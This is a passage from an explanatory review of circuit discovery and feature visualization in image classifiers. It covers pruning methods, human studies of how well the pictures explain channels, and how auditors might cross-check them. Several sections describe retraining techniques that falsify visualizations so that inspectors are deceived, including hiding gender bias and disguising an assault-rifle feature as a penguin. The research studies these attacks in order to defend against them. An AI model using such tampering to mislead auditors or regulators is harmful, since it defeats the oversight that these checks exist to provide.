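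The scores can also mislead because each weight is scored while all the others are still in place. Suppose either of two kernels is enough to silence a channel that inhibits the head. Removing one changes nothing, so both can have low scores, but removing both lets the channel inhibit the head. FORCE was meant to address this by recalculating the scores as the network shrinks. Hamblin and colleagues point out that each round then builds on the previous round's estimates, so errors can accumulate. In their tests, FORCE brought little improvement.

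A kernel can have a high score even if removing it has little predicted effect on the head's average activation, because the score ignores the signs of the products. In the worked example, kernel A has the highest score, but its two products are 0.20 and −0.20, so the straight-line formula predicts no change in the average if the whole kernel is removed. Removing B should lower the average by 0.18, and removing C should lower it by 0.06. A may still matter, because effects that cancel on average can be large on individual images.

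The obvious alternative is to remove each connection and measure the result. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) did this in vision transformers in *Seeing Through Circuits*. They used software to paint over the object in a copy of each photograph. Then, for one connection between the network's components at a time, they replaced the signal from the original photograph with the signal from the altered copy. They left a connection out of the circuit if replacing its signal made little difference to the score for the correct category.

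In one of the networks, the extracted circuits reached nearly perfect accuracy on the chosen category with fewer than 10% of the connections. The best gradient-based method needed about ten times as many connections for comparable accuracy. The simplest gradient-based estimate did hardly better than removing connections at random.

The factor of ten may not carry over to AlexNet, because a vision transformer is a different kind of network and replacing a signal is not the same as deleting a kernel. The result does show that a gradient estimate can be far from the effect of a real removal in a network that people use. The drawback of real removal is that it takes a lot of computation, because testing every kernel behind a conv5 head in AlexNet separately would require running the whole set of images about 185,000 times.

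Mistaken scores are a limited problem for the pruned circuit, because the correlation test measures the head after the kernels are removed, and badly wrong scores would usually lower the correlation. The diagram has no such check, since the scores alone determine which channels appear and how dark the lines are. This makes possible the retraining that Nanfack and colleagues later devised, which changes the scores while the head still works.

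### Searches that start from a concept or a photograph

Other automated methods begin with something in the images instead of a chosen channel. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, start from a few examples of a concept. For each pair of channels in neighbouring layers, they multiply the earlier channel's activation by the gradient of the later channel's response. They then pick a fixed number of channels per layer and go back and forth through the layers, revising the choice until it stops changing.

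Pruning with 100 photographs of cars recovered all four channels in the hand-traced car circuit of InceptionV1, along with others that responded to cars. This is a useful check because Olah's group had found the circuit differently, by looking for the largest weights.

To test whether their circuits affect the output, Rajaram and colleagues built a dataset in which each image combines two objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, and each label names the pair. They retrained InceptionV1 on it, extracted a circuit for each object and blocked the signal through that circuit. When they blocked the sports-car circuit on an image of a sports car with a loafer, the network no longer identified the car and was about equally likely to predict any label that included a loafer.

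Blocking channels chosen for their large weights had almost no effect, much like blocking channels at random. Blocking the most active channels had a clear effect, but a smaller one than blocking the channels that Rajaram and colleagues' method found. This is further evidence, now from an image classifier, that large weights are a poor guide to which parts of a model matter, even though they happened to lead to the right channels for cars.

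Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, go further and look for several circuits in one photograph. They start from channels that respond unusually strongly to it, within the top 1% of their responses across the dataset, and work forwards through the network. A channel joins the circuit if it passes two tests:

- Its activation falls sharply when Kwon and colleagues set the previous channel to zero.
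- Its top-activating images overlap with those of the previous channel by more than the average for the layer.

The researchers found 17 circuits for a photograph of a scoreboard and labelled some of them as sky, flags and a clock. This breakdown is much closer to what a person might want to know about a photograph than a single "scoreboard" circuit would be.

Kwon and colleagues checked the circuits by removing their channels and measuring the network's output scores on 100 photographs. In ResNet-50, a deeper classifier than AlexNet, the average score fell from 17.17 to 6.41. Removing the same number of channels at random lowered it to 15.66, and removing that many from outside the circuits lowered it to 16.12. The contrast was smaller in MobileNetV3, a network designed for phones, where removing the circuits lowered the score from 17.34 to 12.95 and removing random channels lowered it to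 15.01. In a survey, 33 people rated the circuits' relevance to the photograph at an average of 3.65 out of 5.

The comparison with random channels is weak because the circuits start from channels that are unusually active on the photograph, and Rajaram and colleagues had found that removing very active channels does damage by itself. Equally active channels outside the circuits would have been a more informative comparison.

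| Method | Node | Connection | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamblin and colleagues | Channel | Kernel | The head's activations in the pruned network correlate with the originals |
| Rajaram and colleagues | Channel | Activation × gradient between neighbouring layers | Accuracy falls on images with the concept when the circuit is blocked |
| Kwon and colleagues | Channel | Effect of zeroing the earlier channel, plus shared top-activating images | Output scores fall when the circuit's channels are removed |
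| Żukowska and colleagues | Attention head or processing block | Signal passed between components | The circuit alone still classifies the category correctly |

Hamblin's and Żukowska's groups test whether a circuit is sufficient by running it without the rest of the network. Rajaram's and Kwon's groups test whether it is necessary by removing it. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if a network had two separate mechanisms for recognising a clock, each would be sufficient but neither would be necessary. Kwon and colleagues describe their removal test as a measure of faithfulness, but it doesn't show that the circuit is sufficient, so their figures aren't comparable with Hamblin's correlations.

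Each method's definition of a connection also limits what it can find. Kwon and colleagues set negative effects to zero, so their circuits can't include inhibition like that between the left-facing and right-facing dog-head pathways in InceptionV1. Hamblin's score treats excitatory and inhibitory kernels alike.

The methods also differ in how much they rely on images that represent the channels. Hamblin's method selects kernels by their scores and uses the images only to help a person read the circuit. If someone retrained the network to give a channel misleading top-activating images, the labels on the diagram would be wrong, but the method might well select the same kernels. Kwon's method uses top-activating images to help decide which channels belong together, so misleading images could change the circuit itself.

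## Whether a channel's picture shows what the channel does

Circuit diagrams usually label their channels with synthetic visualizations, so trusting a diagram means trusting those pictures. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a channel's picture without changing how the channel behaves on the images that matter. They altered two classifiers to show that this is possible, then looked for a similar mismatch in an unaltered classifier. They also proved a limit on what such pictures can guarantee.

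### Accurate networks with false pictures

Optimized images don't look much like photographs at any stage of optimization, so a network can respond to photographs as it always did and to optimized images in some unrelated way.

Geirhos and colleagues changed the pictures of all the outputs in InceptionV1's last layer, where each output is the score for one category. In one version, every output got the picture that belonged to a different category. The network classified 69.146% of ImageNet photographs correctly before the change and 68.744% after it. They could also choose the picture freely, and gave one output the Mona Lisa. In a layer of ResNet-50, they gave all 512 channels nearly identical pictures without changing the network's accuracy.

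The changes would also have been hard to detect with unusual photographs. On 5,878 photographs of things outside ImageNet's categories, the altered ResNet-50 always gave the same label as the original, and the altered InceptionV1 did so 98.62% of the time. The group also falsified the channel pictures of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, though its accuracy fell slightly, from 63.924% to 63.784%.

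These manipulations require someone who controls the network and wants to deceive. They matter in cases like the one Heo and colleagues imagined, where a developer gives a regulator a doctored model. Geirhos and colleagues advise regulators in that position not to rely on visualizations. They also expect that anyone who knew about a particular trick could build a detector for it, and that someone would then invent another. But most people who study circuits work on networks that nobody has tampered with. For them, the altered networks prove only that a channel's picture can fail to show what the channel does. Whether this happens in ordinary training remains an open question.

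### How an ordinary network processes the two kinds of image

Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unaltered InceptionV1 processes visualizations and photographs. They reasoned that if a visualization explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same channels throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They used visualizations of the last layer's outputs because the purpose of those outputs is known.

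They picked ten ImageNet categories at random, made ten visualizations for each, and left out any photographs that the network misclassified. At each layer, they compared the activations from two images using Spearman's rank correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, measures how far two rankings agree. They then rescaled the result:

normalized similarity = (v − d) / (s − d)

Here v is the average correlation between a category's visualizations and its photographs, s is the average between two photographs of the same category, and d is the average between two photographs of different categories. The normalized similarity is 1 if the network processes a visualization just like another photograph of the category, and 0 if the visualization has no more in common with the category than an unrelated photograph does. With invented values of s = 0.5, d = 0.3 and v = 0.35, it would be 0.25.

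The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, a visualization of a cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as a photograph of an aeroplane did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Other measures of correlation gave the same result.

Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a picture can have odd colours or textures and still show the right object. Differences in the middle layers matter more, because researchers have described many of the channels there as detectors for parts of objects, and a useful picture of a cat should activate the same ones as a photograph of a real cat.

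The visualizations' poor scores can't be explained by the degree of unfamiliarity found in the photographs from outside ImageNet's categories. The group tested these photographs after a reviewer suggested that any unfamiliar image might score badly. In all but the last few layers, two of them that showed the same kind of thing were still much more alike than a visualization and a photograph of the same ImageNet category. Visualizations may be far less familiar to the network than any photograph, but that would hardly justify relying on them.

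Geirhos and colleagues conclude that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images". This conclusion seems too broad for a test of ten categories in one network with one visualization method. The correlation also compares activations position by position, with 802,816 values in the largest layer, so an image with the right features in unusual places would score low. Optimized images often repeat a pattern across the whole frame, which may explain part of their low score, though it's hard to say how much.

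A high score wouldn't prove a picture right either. The group's example is a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If a channel responds only to the grass but its picture shows a realistic cow in a field, the picture will pass the check and still mislead people.

An image optimized in the full network could activate the head through kernels outside the circuit, which would make it a poor label for the circuit. Hamblin and colleagues' images are less likely to have this problem because they come from the pruned network. The check covered only the last layer's outputs, whereas circuits usually explain channels deeper inside the network, so it doesn't show how common the problem is there.

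Newer methods are designed to keep the optimized image closer to real ones. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have much the same distribution as those from a set of real reference images, instead of maximizing the activation. For a channel inside the network, the references are the crops of photographs that activate it most, and the method gives more weight to activations that contribute to that channel.

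The resulting pictures of categories are much easier to recognise. ResNet-50 assigned 99.90% of them to the intended category, compared with 21.30% of those made with the standard method from 2017. CLIP, which was not used to make the pictures, classified 66.62% of them correctly, compared with 6.73% of those made with the standard method and 69.11% of real photographs.

These pictures would probably do better on the similarity check too, but partly because the optimization rewards activations like those of real images. They also depend on the photographs chosen as references. If a channel's top-activating images are misleading, a picture built to match them is likely to mislead in the same way, so it isn't independent evidence.

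### What two extremes leave open

Better optimization can't remove another limit, which comes from describing a function by its peak. Suppose f(x) is a channel's activation on image x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perfect visualization method would find the image x_max with the highest activation, f_max, and the image x_min with the lowest, f_min. An interpreter then uses some rule D to turn these four facts into a prediction for every other image. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for every rule D and every function f, there is a function f′ with the same four facts for which

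max over x of |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

The left side is the rule's largest error on f′, and the right side is half the function's range. A rule that ignores the images and always predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max is never off by more than half the range. So if we know only the two extremes, no rule can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint.

Two functions on the interval from 0 to 1 show why:

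f₁(x) = 0 up to x = ½, then 2x − 1

f₂(x) = 2x up to x = ½, then 1

The functions f₁ and f₂ both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. A prediction of 0.7 there is off by 0.3 if the function is f₂ and by 0.7 if it is f₁. The safest prediction is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 either way. Because of the flat stretches, f₁ also reaches its minimum at other points, as f₂ does its maximum. Tilting those stretches very slightly would leave each function with a single minimum and a single maximum, and would barely change the gap at x = 0.5.

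Knowing that a function never falls doesn't help, because neither f₁ nor f₂ ever falls. Knowing that it is a neural network doesn't help either, because a large enough network can represent any function made of straight pieces. Knowing the extremes doesn't even guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the proved limit on the error drops from half the range to a quarter of it. The extremes fully determine a function only in very simple cases, such as a straight line in one variable.

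This is a worst-case result. For each function, it gives another that would mislead the interpreter, but it doesn't show that training ever produces such a pair, let alone how often. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their examples are simple enough for a network to learn. They leave open how likely a network is to learn them, since answering that would require a much better theory of what training produces.

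The theorem is also about the largest error over all possible images, most of which are noise that no one will ever feed to a classifier. A rule that went wrong only on noise would be good enough in practice. People interpreting a channel also usually know more than its two extremes. Geirhos and colleagues say that the argument extends to someone who sees the five or ten highest points instead of one. But it doesn't cover someone who has also measured the channel across its whole range, as Olah's group did for curve detectors.

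### How well people predict activations from pictures

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether pictures help people predict how real channels respond. They showed people two photographs, one that activated an InceptionV1 channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and asked them to pick the strong one. For help, people saw nine images that activated the channel most and nine that activated it least, either all synthetic or all photographs.

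With synthetic images, people were right 82% (±4%) of the time. With photographs, they were right 92% (±2%) of the time and answered almost four seconds faster on average. Without any reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The first experiment had only ten participants, but photographs also worked better in a second experiment with 23. When people saw only one strongly activating image, as in many circuit diagrams, accuracy fell to about 65% for a synthetic image and 73% for a photograph.

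Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. Using channels that researchers had picked as especially easy to interpret did not help much either. This counts against the suspicion that published visualizations look informative only because someone selected the best ones.

The comparison may favour photographs, because people were matching photographs to photographs. Borowski and colleagues argue that the explanation is meant to predict how a channel responds to natural images, which seems fair for a classifier of photographs. But correct matches could also hide a misunderstanding. If a channel responds to branches and its top photographs all show birds on branches, a person who believes it detects birds will still choose the right photograph most of the time.

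Optimized images are supposed to avoid this problem by isolating what causes the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether they do in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square hiding a different area. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. People then had to say which copy activated the channel more strongly.

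People who saw synthetic images were right 67% of the time, and people who saw photographs did about equally well. People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible, which requires no knowledge of the channel, gave 63%. Pictures of any kind therefore added only a few points, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign that synthetic images had a special advantage. The study's two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the participants recruited online.

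Covering part of an image with a square is a crude test, because the square can hide several features at once or only part of the one that matters. A finer test might have shown a difference between the two kinds of picture. Still, if synthetic images isolated causes as well as people had hoped, they would probably have shown some advantage even in this test.

The choice of network doesn't seem to explain these results. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph test on 767 units in nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all their quality checks. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images in every network where they tested both. With photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time. Larger or more accurate networks were no easier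 to interpret.

They then made the question slightly harder for two of the networks by taking the strong photograph from around the 99th percentile of the channel's activations instead of the very top. People who had photographs for help did much worse than before, and people who had synthetic images fell close to chance. They had learned something from the pictures about the extreme top of the channel's range, but very little about the part just below it. The theorem allows for this, but doesn't predict that it would happen so close to the top.

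Polysemantic channels may account for some of the failures. Pictures of a channel that responds to both cat faces and cars can be accurate but of little help with a third thing it responds to. A low score can therefore reflect a channel that has no simple description, which choosing different pictures would not change.

Their theory also led Geirhos and colleagues to expect that people would find channels easier to interpret when the activation changes in a simpler way. For 84 units in InceptionV1, they measured how sharply the optimization path turned at the beginning when it started from a photograph. People scored somewhat higher on units whose paths began straighter (the correlation between turning and score was −0.36). But a second measure, which covered the whole path, showed no relation to the scores, and the group calls the evidence preliminary.

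Görgün and colleagues also tested VITAL's pictures with 58 participants, who rated how well pictures matched a category name, rated how closely a channel's pictures resembled the crops that activated it most, and described a picture in their own words. VITAL beat the older methods on all three tasks. The second result is less impressive because VITAL builds its pictures to match the activations from crops of that kind. Recognising what a picture shows is also easier than predicting how a channel will respond to a new photograph.

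### Biased samples of what activates a channel

A more recent criticism covers both kinds of picture. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a good explanation of a channel is a whole distribution of images. On average these images should activate the channel to some chosen level, and apart from that they should be as similar as possible to natural images in general. The distribution that meets both conditions is

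q(x) ∝ p(x) × e^(β s(x))

where p(x) is how common image x is among natural images, s(x) is how strongly it activates the channel, and β sets how much to favour strong activations. Every natural image keeps some chance of appearing, but the chance grows with its activation.

Collecting all the images above some threshold gives a different sample from the formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of photographs activate a channel at level 1, 9% at level 2 and 1% at level 3. If a researcher keeps everything from level 2 upwards, 90% of the collection will be level 2 images, and raising the threshold to 3 would remove all of them. With e^β set to 10, the formula gives a more even mixture of 32% at level 1, 32% at level 2 and 36% at level 3. The average activation is about the same, 2.04 compared with 2.1 for the threshold of 2.

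Researchers usually show the ten photographs, out of a million, that activate a channel most strongly. This has the opposite problem, because all ten come from the extreme end of the channel's activations. Zhou and colleagues note that searching a finite dataset this way often brings up the same few striking examples. For example, the top photographs for the curve detector mostly showed clocks.

Their claim that thresholds are unstable depends partly on how they measure distance. They prove that moving a threshold very slightly can make the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new collections infinite, but this happens as soon as one collection contains any images that the other excludes. In a simulation with points on a plane in place of images, a small step in the target activation shifted about 3.5% of the threshold sample and 1.9% of the weighted one, at the highest level they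 tried. This favours their formula, but the difference is modest.

Optimized images are biased because they show only the single best-scoring image, which can be unlike the typical case. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 60. Something similar can happen with an image made of thousands of pixels. The constraints used to suppress noise add another bias, since penalizing sharp changes between pixels assumes that natural images are smooth.

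Zhou and colleagues sample from their distribution with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a realistic image in many small steps. At each step, they push the image towards a higher activation. They tested this on 100 features that a variant of the sparse autoencoder found in DINOv3, a recent vision model. Four people scored sets of images from 1 to 4 for how clearly each set showed a shared concept. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for a recent optimization method and 1.95 for one that steers a generator with text prompts.

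That study did not include ordinary photographs, which had beaten synthetic images in the earlier experiments, so it can't show that the new pictures improve on the simplest alternative. A clear picture can also be incorrect. A generator trained on natural images tends to produce natural-looking results, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss things the model uses that don't look natural. Görgün and colleagues also worry that generators make it hard to tell which parts of an image come from the network under study and which come from the generator.

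### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

None of these groups wants people to stop making visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues recommend them for exploration, but not for confirming a hypothesis. They also say visualizations should always be used alongside other methods, such as looking at photographs from the dataset. The 2017 article that set out the standard method also warned that pictures would never be enough on their own.

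Görgün and colleagues looked for the channels that contributed most to the category "pineapple" and found that some of these channels' pictures showed groups of fruit. Many of the training photographs show pineapples that way, so the network may have learned to rely on the other fruit. One could test this by comparing its scores for a pineapple alone and a pineapple in a fruit bowl. A misleading picture does little harm in this kind of exploration, because the test will reveal the mistake.

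This defence of the pictures is reasonable, but it doesn't cover how many circuit diagrams use them. Unlike the curve circuit, most circuits in deeper layers have little evidence independent of pictures. Pruning can show that a set of kernels reproduces the head's activations, but not what the head or the earlier channels detect. When a diagram labels a channel a dog's ear because of its visualization, and nobody tests the label further, the picture serves as confirmation.

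In the test with covered photographs, people who saw five top-activating photographs and four synthetic images did no better than people who saw only photographs or only synthetic images. Nanfack's group has also shown that someone can change which photographs activate a channel most strongly.

Photographs from the whole range of a channel's activations, like the 800 or so that Cammarata sorted for one curve detector, would give a fuller account of what the channel does. They would also be harder to falsify, because an attacker would have to change most of the channel's behaviour to change them all. But someone would have to sort hundreds of images for each channel, and even a small diagram can have a dozen or more channels.

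## Using one kind of picture to check the other

Comparing a channel's synthetic visualization with its top-activating images is a quicker check than sorting hundreds of photographs. A mismatch can expose an alteration that changes only one kind of picture, as when Geirhos and colleagues falsified the synthetic visualizations.

### Replacing the photographs

Before their work on circuits, Nanfack and colleagues did the reverse and retrained AlexNet to change its channels' top-activating images. They combined a penalty for departing from the original outputs with one of two fooling losses. The first, called push-down, starts from the ten photographs that activate each channel most:

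push-down loss = Σ ‖f_j(x)‖², summed over every channel j in the layer and its ten top photographs x

Here ‖f_j(x)‖² is the sum of the squared activations in channel j's grid. Training lowers the activations on those ten photographs towards zero, so other photographs take their places. The group trained for two passes through ImageNet, halving the weight on the fooling loss whenever accuracy had dropped by more than 0.5% and doubling it whenever the drop was under 0.1%.

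Fooling a single channel this way is too easy to prove much. It lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 0.04%, but deleting the channel lowered it by only 0.2%. The group therefore attacked all the channels in a layer at once. Switching the channels off can't satisfy that attack's loss, because the later layers would then receive no input.

| Retraining | Kendall's tau | CLIP-δ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
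| AlexNet conv5, no fooling loss | 0.969 | 0.001 | 56.5% |
| AlexNet conv1, push-down | 0.682 | 0.043 | 56.1% |
| AlexNet conv2, push-down | 0.612 | 0.056 | 56.3% |
| AlexNet conv3, push-down | 0.573 | 0.127 | 56.1% |
| AlexNet conv4, push-down | 0.548 | 0.205 | 56.2% |
| AlexNet conv5, push-down | 0.530 | 0.249 | 56.2% |
| AlexNet conv5, push-up | 0.654 | 0.150 | 56.3% |
| EfficientNet, one late block, push-down | 0.503 | 0.262 | 77.5% |

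The tau and CLIP-δ values are averages over the channels. The top photographs for conv5:2 originally showed mosques, a cocktail shaker, a stupa and a teapot. After push-down, they showed binoculars, a tripod, a soap dispenser, a beer bottle and a mortarboard. None of ten randomly sampled conv5 channels kept any of its original top five photographs.

The early layers were harder to manipulate. Nanfack and colleagues suggest this is because there are fewer weights to adjust before these layers, and because their channels must still extract edges and colours for the later layers to work.

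The second fooling loss, push-up, tries to put chosen photographs at the top of every channel's list. The group picked 100 photographs of goldfish as decoys:

push-up loss = Σ max(0, activation on photograph x − activation on decoy d), summed over channels, photographs and decoys

If a peacock activates a channel at 5 and a goldfish at 3, that pair adds 2 to the loss. Once the goldfish activates the channel more strongly than the peacock, the pair adds nothing. The paper prints the top six photographs for conv5:43. Before the attack, they showed flowers, corn and small dogs. Afterwards, five of the six were goldfish. The attack didn't work on every channel. In another random sample of ten, two had no goldfish among their top five photographs.

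CLIP-δ can be low even when the change is obvious to a viewer. For conv5:170, the printed photographs changed from four peacocks, a bell pepper and a tree frog to five goldfish and one peacock, but the score was only 0.070.

### Whether the new photographs are false

Tau gives a rough idea of whether the channels still behaved as before, since the share of pairs that swap order is (1 − tau)/2. In conv5, that share was under 2% after harmless fine-tuning and almost a quarter after push-down. Channels with a tau above 0.5 kept much of their behaviour, as Nanfack and colleagues say, but they also lost a good deal of it, so some of the new photographs may correctly describe a changed channel.

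After push-down, the top photographs for conv5:9 changed from terriers and pieces of furniture to barrels, a space heater and a saltshaker. Hamblin and colleagues had found that conv5:9, in an AlexNet they had trained further, responded to both terrier faces and metal cylinders. If the channel numbers correspond between the two models, as they probably do, push-down may have suppressed the channel's response to terriers and exposed its response to cylinders. Tau for this channel was 0.072, so the rest of the ranking changed too, but the barrels don't seem to be an artifact of push-down.

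The replacement was also less complete on photographs that the attacker hadn't trained on. In ImageNet's validation set, every channel the group sampled lost at least one of its original top five photographs, and some, such as conv5:37 and conv5:50, lost all of them. Goldfish also appeared among the top validation photographs after push-up. An auditor who uses their own photographs would therefore see a weaker version of the deception.

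### What happened to the synthetic pictures

The group made synthetic visualizations for several of the attacked conv5 channels and found them "largely unaffected". The most common change was a gradual variation in brightness or colour over the old pattern. One channel's synthetic picture still suggested cats when most of its top photographs showed goldfish, so an auditor who looked at both would have seen that something was wrong.

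This evidence is weaker than the evidence on photographs because the group judged the synthetic pictures by eye, on a handful of channels, and gave no similarity scores. They also warn against concluding that synthetic pictures are harder to falsify, because neither fooling loss tried to change them. Their explanation is that the retraining mostly changed the weights of conv5 itself, which comes after several steps that shrink the grids. That would leave the finer patterns from earlier layers unchanged.

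### Whack-a-mole

A channel's old meaning might also turn up elsewhere, which Nanfack and colleagues call the whack-a-mole problem. Suppose someone swaps two channels in conv5, along with all their incoming kernels and outgoing weights. The network computes exactly what it did before, but each of the two channel numbers now has the other's pictures. A comparison by channel number would show a complete change, even though every picture is still in the layer.

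To test whether a channel's meaning had moved to another channel, the researchers compared its original top photographs with those of every other channel in the retrained layer and took the highest similarity. They divided this by the highest similarity to another channel before retraining, so scores of 0.80 before and 0.78 afterwards would give a ratio of 0.975. A ratio well above 1 would mean that the meaning had moved. The averages for AlexNet ranged from 0.962 to 0.996, and a second measure, based on Kendall's tau, also gave little sign of movement in conv5.

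The most suspicious case was conv5:193, whose original photographs closely resembled those of conv5:163 after the attack. But conv5:193 already had a near twin, conv5:90, before the retraining, and its ratio was 0.991. The group concludes that whack-a-mole was minimal, but acknowledges that its measures may be imperfect.

The test checks whether one channel has taken over the meaning of another in the same layer. It would miss a meaning that had spread over several channels, which is a real possibility because of superposition.

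The group's third attack, meant to hide gender bias in AlexNet, gives a reason to worry about this. The group used about 14,000 photographs of people, labeled by gender, and chose 200 units in the second-to-last layer that an automatic tool had described with words such as "face" or "person". They retrained the network so that each unit's activations had the same average, and the same average square, for men and for women. An earlier version that adjusted activations only for the top photographs had failed to carry over to new ones.

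After this retraining, the units' top photographs showed a more even mix of men and women, but the network's decisions hardly changed. The gap between the two groups in how often AlexNet correctly recognised a baseball player fell from 76.9 to 73.1 percentage points, and overall accuracy went from 56.45% to 56.56%. AlexNet computes its category scores from this layer alone, so the information behind the gap must still pass through it, perhaps in units outside the 200 or in combinations of units. The new photographs may therefore describe the individual units quite accurately and still mislead someone about the network.

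### Photographs as a check on synthetic pictures

Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2025) showed in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* that someone can also replace a chosen channel's synthetic picture while largely keeping the channel's behaviour on real images. They then tested whether top-activating images would reveal the change.

The researchers tried this on two altered networks. In one, a ResNet-50, the alteration had made the synthetic picture for the "wolf spider" output resemble a Dalmatian. They had trained the other, a weapon detector built on CLIP, to classify assault rifles as harmless. The picture for the feature that responded to assault rifles now showed a penguin, so an auditor who relied on it would have no reason to suspect that the detector misclassified rifles.

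For each feature, Bareeva and colleagues collected the 100 test photographs that activated it most before the alteration and the 100 that did so afterwards. They compared the two sets with the Jaccard coefficient:

J(A, B) = number of photographs in both sets / number in at least one set

The Jaccard coefficient, J, is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The wolf spider's two sets of 100 shared 72 photographs and contained 128 different photographs between them, so J = 72/128 ≈ 0.56. The rifle feature scored 0.84, so about 91 of the 100 photographs stayed. The wolf spider's score makes the result look worse than it is, because each replaced photograph lowers the numerator and raises the denominator.

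The top nine photographs also kept their general subject in both networks. The rifle feature's top 100 contained no penguins, and the wolf spider feature's top 100 contained one Dalmatian, ranked first. An auditor who looked only at the top photograph would have seen a Dalmatian in both kinds of picture and concluded that they agreed. In further examples from *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, the highest-ranked photographs sometimes changed substantially, but those further down the list often still showed the original subject.

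These results are encouraging, but the retraining made them likely because it penalised changes to the features' activations on real photographs. For the weapon detector, those included 200 photographs of assault rifles and 200 of penguins. The test therefore shows that photographs can expose an attacker who tries to keep a feature working normally, but an attacker who expected this check might not try to. Both features also had known meanings. It would be harder to tell which photographs fit a channel deep inside a network, because its meaning usually isn't known.

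### Checking without the original network

Bareeva and colleagues' comparison needs the original network. An auditor who sees only the altered network, like the regulator in Heo and colleagues' story, can still compare the two kinds of picture within it.

Comparing the two kinds of picture would probably have revealed the change in the wolf spider case. Most of the top photographs still fitted the old meaning, while the synthetic picture had moved away from it. Measured by CLIP, which can compare an image with a phrase, the synthetic picture's similarity to "an image of a wolf spider" fell from 0.29 to 0.23, while its similarity to "an image of a dalmatian" rose from 0.23 to 0.31. An auditor could calculate the two figures for the altered network without having the original. The alteration lowered the network's accuracy from 76.13% to 75.13%, which would not look suspicious by itself.

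A mismatch between the two pictures doesn't show which one is wrong. After push-up, the goldfish photographs were misleading and the synthetic cat was closer to the channel's original role. In the wolf spider's case the photographs were the better guide, so an auditor who always trusted photographs would be misled only in the first case. To tell which picture is wrong, the auditor would need the slower kinds of evidence that Olah's group gathered for curve detectors.

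Mismatches also occur in networks that nobody has tampered with. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) points out that a channel's top nine photographs may reflect only one of several things it responds to, and that a dataset may lack the images that would activate it most. A synthetic picture could then show something else the channel really does respond to. An auditor would need to know how often ordinary channels produce mismatches before using one as evidence of tampering, and neither Nanfack's nor Bareeva's group gives a rate.

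The choice of photographs matters too. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that their check needs labelled test images and may work less well on images unlike those the network was trained for. If an auditor's collection contained no assault rifles, the rifle feature's top photographs would show whatever came closest, and might suggest a harmless meaning. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a case of this in a language model, where the sentences that most activated one neuron suggested a different meaning in each of three datasets.

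If an attacker changes both kinds of picture together, the two could agree and both be misleading, so better photographs would not help. Nanfack and colleagues later changed both at once while reducing accuracy by less than 1%.

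## A retrained AlexNet whose pictures change but whose circuits mostly remain

Nanfack and colleagues' retraining method, ProxPulse, changes both kinds of picture. They chose two photographs and trained AlexNet further so that every channel in one layer would respond very strongly to those photographs and to images close to them. As in their earlier attacks, they penalized any departure from the original network's outputs. After this training, a channel's top-activating images in a dataset are different, and an image optimized for the channel usually looks a little like the chosen photographs.

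The group ran ProxPulse on conv5 and conv4 in separate experiments. They then used Hamblin and colleagues' pruning method to extract circuits from the retrained networks and see whether the circuits had changed along with the pictures.

### Both kinds of picture in a whole layer

| Network and layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Kendall's tau | CLIP-δ | Similarity among synthetic pictures |
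|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet conv5 | 56.5% | 56.0% | 0.746 | 0.364 | 0.983 |
| AlexNet conv4 | 56.5% | 55.7% | −0.276 | 0.282 | 0.988 |
| ResNet-50, an early layer | 80.3% | 79.6% | −0.377 | 0.126 | 0.975 |

The last three columns are averages over the layer's channels, and tau compares each channel's ranking of images before and after the retraining. For conv5, accuracy fell in most categories, but by different amounts.

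Almost every channel in the two AlexNet layers ended up with much the same synthetic picture. The exceptions came out as noise, which also happens in the original network, and the group left such pictures out of the similarity scores. Most channels in a layer also came to share their top photographs. When the group used one chosen photograph instead of two, some of the synthetic pictures hardly changed.

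The average similarity was 0.983, compared with 0.872 after push-down and 0.911 after push-up on conv5, which had both left the synthetic pictures largely unchanged. CLIP evidently gives most pairs of optimized images high similarity scores, so the rise to 0.983 is a bigger change than it appears.

ProxPulse also replaced the top photographs in conv5 more thoroughly than push-down did (push-down's CLIP-δ was 0.249), but it disturbed the channels' overall rankings less (push-down's tau was 0.530).

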